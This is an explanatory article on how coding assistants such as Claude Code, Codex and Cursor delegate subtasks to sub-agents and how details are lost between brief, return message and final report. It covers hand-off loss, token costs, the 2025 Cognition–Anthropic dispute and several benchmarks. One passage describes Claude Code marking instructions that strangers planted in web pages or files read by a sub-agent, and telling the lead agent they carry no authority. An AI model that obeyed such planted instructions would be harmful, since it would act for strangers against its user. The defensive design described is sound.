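# Delegation to sub-agents in coding assistants, and what is lost when their results are summarised for the user

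## How a coding assistant hands out work and gets answers back

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to work directly on a person's software. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The user describes a bug to fix or a feature to add in ordinary language, and the assistant searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports the result. For larger jobs, it can split the work among several instances of the model. One instance talks to the user and hands out subtasks, and the others do them out of the user's sight and send back short written answers. The first instance then reports to the user on work that it mostly did not do or read.

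### The agent loop and the context window

The model in a coding assistant runs in a loop. It receives the user's request and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, searching the project or running a command. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured instruction. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of it to choose the next step. The loop stops when the model writes a message without a tool call. Programmers call a model that runs this way an *agent*.

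All of this text has to fit into the *context window*, the most text a model can take into account at once. It is measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that the upper limit is usually about 1,000,000 tokens, and that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000.

An agent's context window fills quickly. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session, 7,850 tokens are loaded before the user types anything. They include general instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and CLAUDE.md, a file of the team's conventions and build commands. The user then writes a 45-token request to fix a login bug. File contents, search results, analysis, edits and test output add about 11,400 tokens before the agent writes its closing summary. Most of that never appears on the user's screen.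 The terminal shows one line for each file the agent reads, and a pass count in place of 1,200 tokens of test output.

Problems start well before the context window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes *context pollution*, where noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, and *context rot*, where performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that long sessions also respond more slowly and cost more. Claude Code can make room by *compacting* the conversation, which means replacing it with a summary. In the simulated session, that summary is 12% as long as the exchanges it replaces, and the exact code the agent read earlier is gone from its window. So an agent that does a long job alone may also end up working from a summary, though this happens later and the summary is of its own work.

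### Four texts

Delegation keeps most of the material from a subtask out of the main context window from the start. The *lead agent* is the model instance that talks to the user, hands out subtasks and writes the final report. A *sub-agent* is a separate instance that the lead agent starts for one subtask, with its own context window. Willison explains that the lead agent uses a sub-agent through an ordinary tool call, sending text and later getting text back.

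Four texts carry the job from the user and back. The user writes a *request*. The lead agent turns it into a *brief*, which tells the sub-agent what to do. The sub-agent works through its own loop of tool calls and finishes with a *return message*, normally the only part of its work that reaches the lead agent. The lead agent then writes the *final report*, in which it tells the user what was done. (Anthropic's term for the brief is the delegation message or prompt, and OpenAI's programming interface has a "root agent" where Anthropic has a "main conversation" or "parent".)

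In the simulated session the user follows up the login fix with a second request: use a sub-agent to research how the project handles session timeouts, then fix it. The four texts have these lengths:

| Text | Writer and reader | Tokens | On the user's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | User to lead agent | 40 | In full |
| Brief | Lead agent to sub-agent | 120 | Nothing |
| Return message | Sub-agent to lead agent | 420 | One line |
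| Final report | Lead agent to user | 1,200 | In full |

The user sees their own request and the lead agent's final reply in full, but not the brief the lead agent gives the sub-agent or the message the sub-agent sends back. After receiving the brief and before replying, the sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files, none of which enter the lead agent's context window.

In a case Willison published, he asked Claude Code to change a page on his website that compares old and new versions of a text, so that a darker red or green would mark the individual characters that had changed. The lead agent first sent a sub-agent to find the relevant code. In the brief, the lead agent asked for page templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling rules, and suggested directories and search words, but left out the purpose of the change. This did no harm because the sub-agent only had to locate the existing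 comparison code, and it reported back the file name, line numbers and library function involved. The lead agent still had the purpose in its own context window and could start editing from there. A sub-agent assigned to make the edit would have needed to know the purpose.

### What a sub-agent starts with

The effect of an omission from the brief depends on what else the sub-agent receives. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts with its own general instructions, basic facts about its environment, the brief, the CLAUDE.md files and a snapshot of the project's state in Git, the system that records changes to the code. It also receives any reusable instructions that its definition lists by name. It does not receive the conversation with the user, the files that the lead agent has already read, or the lead agent's notes from earlier sessions.

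Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, start with less context. Explore searches a code base without changing it, and Plan gathers background before the lead agent proposes a plan. Both skip the main CLAUDE.md files and the Git snapshot to keep research fast and cheap. Anthropic argues that they don't need most project rules, since the lead agent still has those rules in its context window when it reads the results. This works for rules about how to write code, but less well for rules about where to look. Anthropic's own example of a rule that someone must restate is an instruction to ignore a certain directory.

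| What the agent starts with | Ordinary sub-agent | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task from the lead agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The conversation with the user | No | No | Yes |
| Files the lead agent has read | No | No | Yes |
| Main CLAUDE.md files | Yes, by default | No | Yes |
| Git snapshot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lead agent's notes from earlier sessions | No | No | Yes |

A decision the user made in conversation therefore reaches an ordinary sub-agent only through the brief. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers building their own applications on Claude Code, tells them to put file paths, error messages and decisions directly into the brief. Even when a user asks for a particular sub-agent by name, Anthropic says the message still goes to the lead agent, which uses it to write the brief.

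The sub-agent also cannot ask the user questions, as the lead agent can, because Claude Code withholds the tool for doing so from every ordinary sub-agent. Some sub-agents can message the lead agent while they work, and a user who opens a sub-agent's record can type a correction into it. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the sub-agent lacks information, and a sub-agent that never received the user's earlier remark has no sign that anything is missing.

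The exception, shown in the last column of the table, is a *fork*, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the same instructions, tools and model as the agent it copies. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other sub-agent would need too much background, and current versions let the lead agent start one without being asked. A fork also costs less than a fresh sub-agent on a task that needs the same background, because it can reuse text the model has already processed for the main conversation.

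A fork inherits the conversation, so the lead agent doesn't have to guess which earlier remarks will matter. But the fork also inherits any wrong assumptions in the conversation, whereas a fresh sub-agent can review code without them. As with a fresh sub-agent, the fork's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and only its final result returns.

### What comes back

When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code scans its return message before the lead agent reads it. The sub-agent may have read web pages or files containing instructions planted by a stranger, so the scan marks text that imitates Claude Code's output or mentions permission settings. It inserts backslashes and warning lines but, according to Anthropic, never removes or rewords anything. Claude Code also adds a header to inform the lead agent that instructions or claims of approval inside the message carry no authority from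 the user.

The sub-agent's return message is therefore delivered in full. Shortening happens before delivery, when the sub-agent selects what to include, and again afterwards, when the lead agent selects what to pass on. Anthropic warns developers about the second step and suggests instructing the lead agent to reproduce the sub-agent's output word for word.

Claude Code lets sub-agents start sub-agents of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A finding from the lowest layer then passes through three return messages before the lead agent writes the final report. At each step, an agent chooses what to keep from work it did not do.

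An agent working alone also writes a short report at the end. In the simulated session, the agent finishes the login fix with "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." That agent had the test output in its context window when it wrote the report. A lead agent that has delegated the tests has only the sub-agent's account of them, so it cannot report any detail the sub-agent left out. Anthropic lists this layer of indirection between the developer and the work among the drawbacks of delegation.

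Claude Code keeps the detail for a time in each sub-agent's *transcript*, the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results, which is stored separately from the main conversation. The lead agent can also resume most finished sub-agents, with all their earlier results still in place, and question them further (Explore and Plan cannot be resumed). But it has no reason to do so if the message it got back seems complete.

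### Cursor and Codex

Cursor delegates work much as Claude Code does. According to Cursor's *Subagents*, a sub-agent starts with a clean context and cannot see the earlier conversation, so the parent agent writes the necessary information into the prompt. The sub-agent then returns one final message. Sub-agents can nest one layer less deeply than in Claude Code. One built-in type searches code, and another controls a web browser and filters the bulky page data to keep only what is relevant.

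Some users dislike how much this leaves to the parent agent. In the Cursor forum thread *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a customer, Nikolay_Kolev, complained that there was no way to send a sub-agent a message directly and unaltered. A reply explained that the parent agent is instructed to write a highly detailed task description because the sub-agent has no access to the user's message. In this case, the brief had carried over too much from the conversation, and in the parent agent's words instead of the user's.

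Codex returns results much as the other two assistants do. According to OpenAI, sub-agents return summaries, the main thread combines them into one response, and users of the Codex clients can open each sub-agent's thread to look at the work. OpenAI also sells this arrangement as an API that lets agents message one another while they work. OpenAI's sample programs for the API show the user only the root agent's text, and either log the sub-agents' text or discard it.

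Codex appears to pass more of the conversation to its sub-agents than Claude Code does. In August 2026, a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* used Codex to examine its own source code and reported that a new sub-agent inherits the parent's retained conversation unless the parent specifies less. Release notes from Trellis, a developer tool that works with Codex, describe the same default. If these accounts are right, an ordinary Codex sub-agent is closer to a Claude Code fork than to a Claude Code sub-agent, and it would normally receive the user's earlier remarks.

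Full inheritance also has drawbacks. The user who opened the forum thread compared two machines with the same set-up. One had started 360 sub-agents from a long-running session and the other 352 from a new session, and the first used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance. This was one user's uncontrolled comparison, but copying a long conversation hundreds of times would be expected to increase usage. Trellis reports another fault. The inherited text contained the parent's calls for starting sub-agents and a rule to wait for those sub-agents. The sub-agent applied the rule to itself and could end up waiting for itself to finish.

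### A constructed example: the length of a login session

The following case is constructed, and its token counts are invented round numbers. A user is working with a coding assistant on a web service. Early in the conversation the user remarks that people on mobile phones must keep their 30-day login sessions. Some time later the user asks the assistant to make the length of a login session configurable, since the code currently fixes it. The lead agent divides the job among three ordinary sub-agents. (Whether a job like this is worth dividing is a separate question.)

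| Constructed example | Subtask | Tokens of work | Tokens returned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A | Map the code that handles sessions | 60,000 | 900 | 67 to 1 |
| Sub-agent B | Edit the code | 85,000 | 600 | 142 to 1 |
| Sub-agent C | Run the tests | 35,000 | 300 | 117 to 1 |
| All three | | 180,000 | 1,800 | 100 to 1 |
| Final report | Tell the user | 180,000 | 150 | 1,200 to 1 |

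"Tokens of work" counts everything a sub-agent read or wrote: files, tool calls, their results and its own notes. The lead agent receives a hundredth of that amount. The user reads 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words), a twelfth of what the lead agent received.

The remark about mobile phones is only in the lead agent's context window, so sub-agent B will receive it only if the lead agent copies it into B's brief. Otherwise, B may write competent code that uses a single setting to shorten everyone's sessions, including those on phones. This is a *hand-off loss*, a failure caused by a detail that the lead agent had but never passed to the sub-agent that needed it. If the remark had been in CLAUDE.md, B would have received it automatically, though sub-agent A would not have if the lead agent had chosen the Explore type for the mapping. A fork used in place of B would have inherited the remark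 with the rest of the conversation.

The design is meant to produce high ratios like 1,200 to 1. Much of A's work consists of files that it opened and found irrelevant, and much of C's is output from tests that passed. Once A has found the right files and C has counted the failures, the lead agent can continue without the rest. If all three sub-agents returned everything, the lead agent would take on 180,000 tokens, which is close to the 200,000 above which Willison says results tend to get worse. Anthropic warns of a milder form of this problem, in which many sub-agents return detailed results and fill the context window they were meant to keep free.

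The ratio also measures only length. If B's 600 tokens include the sentence "Mobile sessions now follow the new setting too," the lead agent can compare it with the user's remark and catch the mistake. If B instead uses that space to name another function it edited, the ratio is still 142 to 1, but the lead agent misses the mistake.

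## Deciding whether to delegate

Delegation keeps the lead agent's context window clear, but it loses detail and uses extra tokens. Developers have argued about whether that is a good trade since June 2025, when two companies published apparently opposite advice, within 24 hours of each other according to XAGI Labs' *Cognition vs Anthropic*.

### The dispute of June 2025

Cognition makes Devin, a cloud-based coding agent that can take on a whole programming job. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition's Walden Yan argued that agents should share full traces, the record of everything earlier agents read, did and decided, because a single message leaves too much out. He also argued that actions carry implicit decisions, and that agents that decide differently produce work that doesn't fit together.

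Yan's example was a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. A lead agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's post, describes the first sub-agent misreading its subtask and building a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* pairs that background with a photorealistic bird. Each part might be well made, but the lead agent can't combine them into one game.

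Giving both sub-agents the user's original request would prevent the misreading but not the clash, because no request specifies every detail. The sub-agent drawing the background has to choose colours and a scale, and a second sub-agent working at the same time can't see those choices because they exist only in the drawing. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports Yan's view that conflicts over style, programming interfaces and duplicated code persist even when each sub-agent receives everything the main agent has seen. Yan concluded that most people should not try to build multi-agent systems.

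Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's documents to answer complex questions. The feature was already on sale when the post was published. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directed sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reported. Another language model graded the answers for factual accuracy, quality of sources and use of tools. Willison wrote on 14 June 2025 that he had been "pretty skeptical" of such systems until the post persuaded him.

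The improvement required many more tokens. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic's figures, in which a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent would. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Some of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens, and the comparison can't show how much. Anthropic would reply that a single agent has no good way to use that many tokens, since they would all have to pass through one context window.

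### Reading and writing

The two companies were dividing different kinds of work among agents. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* illustrates Anthropic's kind with a request to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This takes about a hundred look-ups, and no sub-agent needs to know what another found. The other kind is like building a game, where the background, bird and pipes have to match, even when every agent has read the full request.

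LangChain, which makes software for building agents, drew the same distinction soon after the two posts. It argued that work that mainly involves reading is easier to run in parallel than work that mainly involves writing, according to Plushcap's summary, *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. Anthropic had also limited its claim. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* lists coding among the tightly interdependent tasks for which the design is less effective.

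Reading is safer to delegate than editing because it leaves the project unchanged. If two sub-agents read the same file, the lead agent has wasted some tokens, but if they both edit it, someone has to reconcile the results and may first have to work out what each sub-agent was assuming.

Agents can search for security flaws independently with little interference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching 15 open-source projects with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Independent agents, each assigned its own stretch of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose their own targets found 266 using 27 million. Roughly half of the 266 lay outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, both approaches used a comparable number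 of tokens per flaw, so communication had not made the agents noticeably more efficient on the same code. An agent that missed a flaw also did not harm the others' work.

The distinction between reading and writing is only a rough guide. A sub-agent told to find "the code that handles sessions" has to decide what counts as handling sessions, and later work may depend on that decision. Some editing, though, can be split into independent parts. Willison suggests using sub-agents to update all the templates affected by a change, provided the files don't depend on each other. A subtask is risky to hand over when it involves decisions that other parts of the job must match, and writing code usually involves more of these than looking something up.

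### Where the two companies stood in 2026

Cognition revised its position on 22 April 2026, announcing that the field had changed and that Devin now used "a few specific flows" with several agents (Cognition, 2026). Yan described these flows in a new article, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one agent still does all the writing while others contribute intelligence. A separate agent reviews the code. A small, fast model can consult a larger, more expensive one on hard points, which Cognition calls a "smart friend". A managing agent can hand out parts of a large job.

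The review agent departs from Yan's principle of sharing full traces. It starts with a clean context, so it doesn't inherit the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code. gu-log, which summarises the article, reports that the review agent finds about two bugs per *pull request* (a set of changes submitted for inclusion in the project), and that about 58% of them are severe. These figures come from Cognition itself, and they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed or how many the original agent would have caught on a second look.

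The managing agent is harder to reconcile with the single-writer rule. Cognition advertises in *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* that Devin splits a big task across parallel cloud agents, manages them and reports back. If those agents all write code, the rule can hold only within each part of the job, and the result depends on how well the manager divides it. Cognition has since extended the idea to longer jobs with Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to Shao's (2026) November report, *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*.

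Anthropic, by contrast, moved towards fewer agents. In its *Building agents* (22 October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises companies to consider merging sub-agents back into the main agent. Many customers had given each department its own sub-agent and added a coordinator to manage them. Details got lost between the agents, responsibilities overlapped and every hand-off added delay. One customer found a single agent roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

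The recommended replacement is a single agent that starts with short descriptions of its tools and instructions and loads the full text only when needed. This removes one of the older reasons for specialist sub-agents, which was to avoid filling one context window with the instructions for every specialty. Sarkis would keep sub-agents where a single agent performs measurably worse as its context fills, where tasks can run in parallel and their context windows can be discarded afterwards, or where one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions.

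Most of Sarkis's cases are business agents, such as those that talk to customers, so the advice doesn't automatically apply to a coding assistant, though the method does. Cornelißen (2026) describes the steps in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German account of the article. A team starts with about ten sample tasks for which it knows what a good result looks like. It then adds one sub-agent at a time, runs each task more than once, and checks both the overall score and which individual tasks had different results. In one example, a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

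Folding a sub-agent into the main agent can also break things. Cornelißen describes a customer-support agent that became faster after the merger but began answering a question about a delivery date by itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist. Having a separate sub-agent had forced a look-up that nobody had written down as a requirement.

Even for research, the gain from sub-agents looks smaller than it did in 2025, since a stronger single agent leaves less for them to add. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that with Claude Opus 4.6, the ability to start sub-agents improved results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The 90.2% came from a different test, an internal evaluation, so the two figures do not measure a decline.

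### What teams gain on coding tasks

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (late 2026) compares single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a coding benchmark. Vals AI, a testing company, ran OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI points out that a user with money to spend could instead raise a single agent's reasoning effort.

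In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from specifications and scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks.

Teams did better partly because they checked their work against the target program more than a single agent did. Some tasks came with a working copy of that program, which an agent could run to see how its own version should behave. When Zhang added one sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to try the working copy first, the agent recovered most of the team's gain at a fraction of the cost. The team's advantage was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work more.

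Another cause was the fresh context window. In every comparison of long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept resuming the old conversation. A user can get that benefit without delegating. Teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which was closer to the structure of the original programs. That may justify using a team on a project that people will maintain for years, even though pass rates don't measure it.

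All of these tasks involved building something new. Changing an existing code base, as in the constructed example, involves more searching through old files, which favours using sub-agents to read. The new code also has to match more conventions, which counts against dividing the edits among sub-agents. Neither study measured how these two effects balance.

### Many writers in one code base

Anthropic's August 2026 research also included an experiment in which agents did depend on each other's work. The researchers told groups of agents to build an open-world fantasy game, played as text in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five models and groups of 10 to 80 agents, and let each group work for 12 hours. An agent submitted its changes as a pull request, and *merging* that request added them to the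 shared version of the game.

The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

The newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened, but for different reasons. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers measured *code sharing*, the proportion that other agents wrote. An agent that wrote 90% of the only file it touched would score 0.1. The median agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview wrote a very high proportion of the code in its files. These agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files.

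| Model | Pull requests with 80 agents | Work on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 876 opened, few closed | Common, with frequent conflicts |
| Opus 4.6 | 980 opened, few closed | Common, with frequent conflicts |
| Opus 4.8 | Most merged | Very little |
| Mythos Preview | Most merged | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | More than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |

The older models did what Yan's argument predicts. The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview suggest a looser one-writer rule, in which a project can have many writers as long as each file has only one. Sonnet 5 is the exception, since its agents shared files and still merged most of their work. So the one-writer rule partly reflects the limits of particular models, and those limits can change within a year.

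But a high merged share doesn't mean that the parts fit together. The merging software detects a conflict when two agents alter the same part of a file. A Mario-style background and a photorealistic bird would sit in separate files and merge without a conflict. Every group's game was bad, with an inscrutable interface and a very steep learning curve, and none ran at a playable speed. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether Sonnet 5 had solved the problem of implicit decisions or only that of colliding edits.

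Copies of the same model tend to make the same implicit decisions without communicating, but this can make coordination harder. They are likely to start on the same piece of work when the group needs them to take different ones. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents decided to create a branch (a separate line of changes in Git) with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The game builders were also largely peers, while a coding assistant has a lead agent that assigns the work. But when the researchers tried a version in which one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work, it made little difference. Anthropic does observe that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with a well-defined input and output. Sub-agents in Claude Code work that way, and a subtask suits them to the extent that the lead agent can specify its input and output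 in advance.

### Four questions before delegating

This evidence suggests a procedure that a lead agent, or the person who writes its instructions, can follow for each subtask.

Before delegating a subtask, the lead agent should consider which decisions the sub-agent will have to make and whether any other part of the job must match them. Anthropic gives examples of subtasks that are easy to separate: tracing how an existing service handles logins, finding the shared function that formats dates, or checking whether a design system already has a suitable component. If the decisions must match others, the lead agent should normally do the subtask itself. If its context window has no room for the work, a fork is safer than a fresh sub-agent because a fork inherits the decisions already made, but two forks running at once still can't see each other's new decisions.

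Whether to delegate a task depends partly on whether the lead agent will need the details later. A short return message can convey a list of file names well, but it tends to lose the reasons for choosing one design over another, which the lead agent may need three steps later when the user asks for a change.

Whether to delegate depends partly on how easily the lead agent can check the result. It can confirm a line number by opening the file, and a test result by running one command. If checking means repeating the work, delegation saves nothing unless the lead agent skips the check. Quick checks also tend to expose a wrong entry in a list more readily than a missing one.

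Delegation uses extra tokens because the lead agent has to write a brief and the sub-agent often has to read files that another agent has already read. Sub-agents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. Anthropic's researchers remark that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it, so a subtask of two or three tool calls is rarely worth handing over. Delegation can also save tokens, because an agent rereads its whole context window at every step and a sub-agent starts with a nearly empty one. Ten steps in a window that already holds 100,000 tokens involve rereading a million tokens, though at a reduced price when the service can reuse text it has already processed.

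A large saving in tokens is a poor reason to delegate a subtask that can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the work. The user can see the cost of tokens on a bill, but a clash between hidden decisions may surface weeks later as a bug.

For the constructed example of the login sessions, whose token counts are invented, the four questions give these answers:

| Constructed example | A: map the code | B: edit the code | C: run the tests |
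|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that other work must match | Few | Many | None |
| Details needed later | File names and line numbers | The change and the reasons for it | Any failures |
| Cheap to check | Yes for what it lists, less so for what it missed | No | Yes |
| Tokens kept out of the lead agent's window | 59,100 | 84,400 | 34,700 |
| Decision | Delegate | Keep | Delegate |

The lead agent can open any location that A names. The remaining danger is that A omits a location, such as a separate file that renews sessions for the mobile app. A text search for the name of the session function would find many of these omissions and would use a few hundred tokens.

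Delegating B would save the most space in the lead agent's context window, but the sub-agent would have to decide whether one setting covers every device, what happens to people who are already logged in, and what the default should be. The user's remark that people on mobile phones must keep their 30-day sessions settles part of this. To check the sub-agent's work properly, the lead agent would have to read the whole change with that remark in mind, which is a good part of the work of making the change.

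C is a good candidate for delegation if the test output is long. The lead agent can confirm a pass by rerunning the command with the output reduced to a count. But C should not be allowed to edit files. If a sub-agent finds a failing test and repairs the code, it becomes a second writer, and its repair may shorten mobile sessions after all. Claude Code lets a user restrict a sub-agent's tools, so the lead agent can remain the only writer without relying on C to follow an instruction.

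If the lead agent delegates A and C, it takes in 85,000 tokens for the editing and 1,200 in return messages, or 86,200 in total. If it did everything itself, it would take in up to 180,000, or somewhat less if it avoided reading the same files twice. Delegation doesn't save time here, because B needs A's map and C needs B's edits, so the subtasks run one after another. On a smaller project, where mapping the code took 5,000 tokens and the tests printed a single line, the lead agent would do better to handle all three subtasks itself.

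The lead agent could also add a reviewer like Cognition's, a fresh sub-agent that reads the finished change and looks for bugs. Review is a separable subtask, and its findings are easy to check against the code. But the reviewer, like B, would need the 30-day requirement in its brief. Without it, the reviewer could approve a well-written change that logs mobile users out early.

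## Writing the brief for a sub-agent

Suppose that the lead agent in the constructed example delegates the edit after all. Sub-agent A has mapped the code, and the lead agent now writes a brief for sub-agent B (constructed, like the rest of the case):

> Make the length of a login session configurable. The code currently fixes it at 30 days in `auth/session.py`. Read the length from the settings file instead. Follow the style of the existing code and report what you changed.

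The brief is short and clear, and B carries it out competently. B adds one setting that applies to every device and leaves the value at 30 days, so the existing tests still pass. Later the user changes the setting to 7 days, and people on mobile phones have to log in again every week. The lead agent had left the user's remark about 30-day mobile sessions out of B's brief.

B could not have made up for this by working harder. It has only the brief, the standing instructions that Claude Code loads for it, and whatever it can find in the project's files. Those files record how the program behaves now, but seldom what its owner wants to protect. Here every session lasts 30 days on every device, so B cannot learn from the code that phones need special treatment.

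The lead agent can make this mistake even while the remark is still in its context window, because the request looks complete without it. Whoever writes the brief has to connect the remark to the request.

### Counting lost details

Losses like this are hard to count, because a researcher would need to know every detail the lead agent should have passed on. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found one kind of detail they could count. Their benchmark, *AppSci-Bench*, tests how well a model builds an AI agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's data and writes a program, which the researchers then run on new cases.

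In the researchers' own set-up, a lead agent conducts the interview and a coding sub-agent writes the program. The sub-agent receives only two pieces of free text from the lead agent, called "task" and "context". Each call to it starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls remain.

The lead agent's general instructions describe how documents will reach the finished program. Each document arrives with three fields, `file_type`, `file_name` and `file_data`, and `file_data` holds the contents. A program that looks for the contents under another name will not find them. The guidance on delegation told the lead agent to give clear, specific descriptions and relevant context, but it did not tell the agent to copy field names exactly.

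In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was making a program to check contracts against company policy. The lead agent told the sub-agent that the input could include files and that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent had to guess the field name. Its program looked under `content`, `data` and `b64` but never under `file_data`, so it never read a contract. The program scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build for the same task, the lead agent told the sub-agent to decode the attachment's file data, and the program scored 0.50.

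The researchers then audited all 292 builds that contained code, from seven models. For tasks with attachments, they checked whether the program mentioned `file_data` at all. For tasks with a required answer format, they counted a failure if the format caused at least half of the test cases to be rejected. They attributed each failure to one of three causes:

- **Hand-off loss:** the lead agent had the field name, but none of its messages to the sub-agent contained it.
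- **Elicitation gap:** the lead agent never obtained the field name.
- **Implementation error:** the sub-agent received the field name and still wrote the program incorrectly.

A better brief helps only with hand-off loss. Closing an elicitation gap takes better questions to the customer, and preventing implementation errors takes better coding or testing.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 had lost the attachment field. The 25 failures over answer formats had other causes: 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors. The 9.9% also counts builds for tasks without attachments, which had no such field to lose. Among the 126 builds with attachments, the rate was 23%, and it varied widely by model:

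| Model | Builds with hand-off loss, out of 18 with attachments |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

The loss rate varied even more by task. The contract-checking task, which the researchers call compliance review, accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, in 42 builds. A task about recorded customer calls had one loss in 42 builds by the same seven models. The researchers point out that the description of the customer-call task mentions decoding `file_data`, while that of the compliance task does not. Lead agents seem to pass on what appears alongside the task and drop what they read elsewhere. The user's early remark about mobile phones could be dropped for the same reason.

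Srivastava and colleagues call their rate a lower bound. If the lead agent supplied the field name only after the sub-agent had written the code, they counted the failure as an implementation error. They also searched only for field names, which a text search can find in a program. A lead agent can also leave out a business rule, a customer's answer or a test condition, but a text search can't detect those omissions.

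It is harder to show that hand-off loss lowers scores than to show that it happens. Compliance builds with the loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for those without it. But 12 of the 18 builds without the loss came from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which never lost the field in the six compliance builds each model made. Both were among the three strongest models in this set-up, so their programs would probably have scored well anyway. Comparing the two Opus 4.8 builds avoids this problem because the model is the same, but two builds are too few to measure an effect. A proper test would add the missing field name to the faulty briefs and run them again.

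Some harm is certain, because a program can't review a contract it never opens. The score measures this harm poorly, since a program that read no contracts still earned 0.37.

### Context loss in bug reports

Developers of other multi-agent systems report similar losses. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) draws on 22,848 issues (bug reports, questions and feature requests), all closed and dating from before mid-November 2025, from 21 projects. A language model and then a human reader narrowed these to 944 that concerned several agents working together. Problems of orchestration and execution were the largest category, at 22.0%, followed by memory and shared state, at 14.7%.

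The researchers list "context loss" under both orchestration and memory. Under orchestration, it means that agents fail to pass on instructions or constraints while they work. Under memory, it means that the system fails to keep or retrieve information the agents are supposed to share. The memory category contains 42 context loss issues, more than any other type.

Many of these losses come from faulty software, and a better-written brief would not prevent them. A user of the PraisonAI project reported that agents kept using example.com instead of the domain the user had specified. The program had failed to pass the context from the agent's memory to its tools, so the tools used a built-in default. In another PraisonAI issue, the program added the user's message to the chat history too late for the receiving agent to see it.

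The count may also miss losses like the one in the constructed example. When a lead agent leaves a requirement out of a brief, no error message appears. The user may never trace the resulting bug to the brief, let alone report it to the software's makers.

### What to put in a brief

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six things for every brief to state: the exact question, the permitted files or sources, the permitted tools and actions, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It also says never to delegate "fix everything". The list is useful, but a lead agent could cover all six points and still omit the remark about phones, unless it included the remark in the criteria for success. Stating the purpose and the user's own constraints as well makes this omission less likely.

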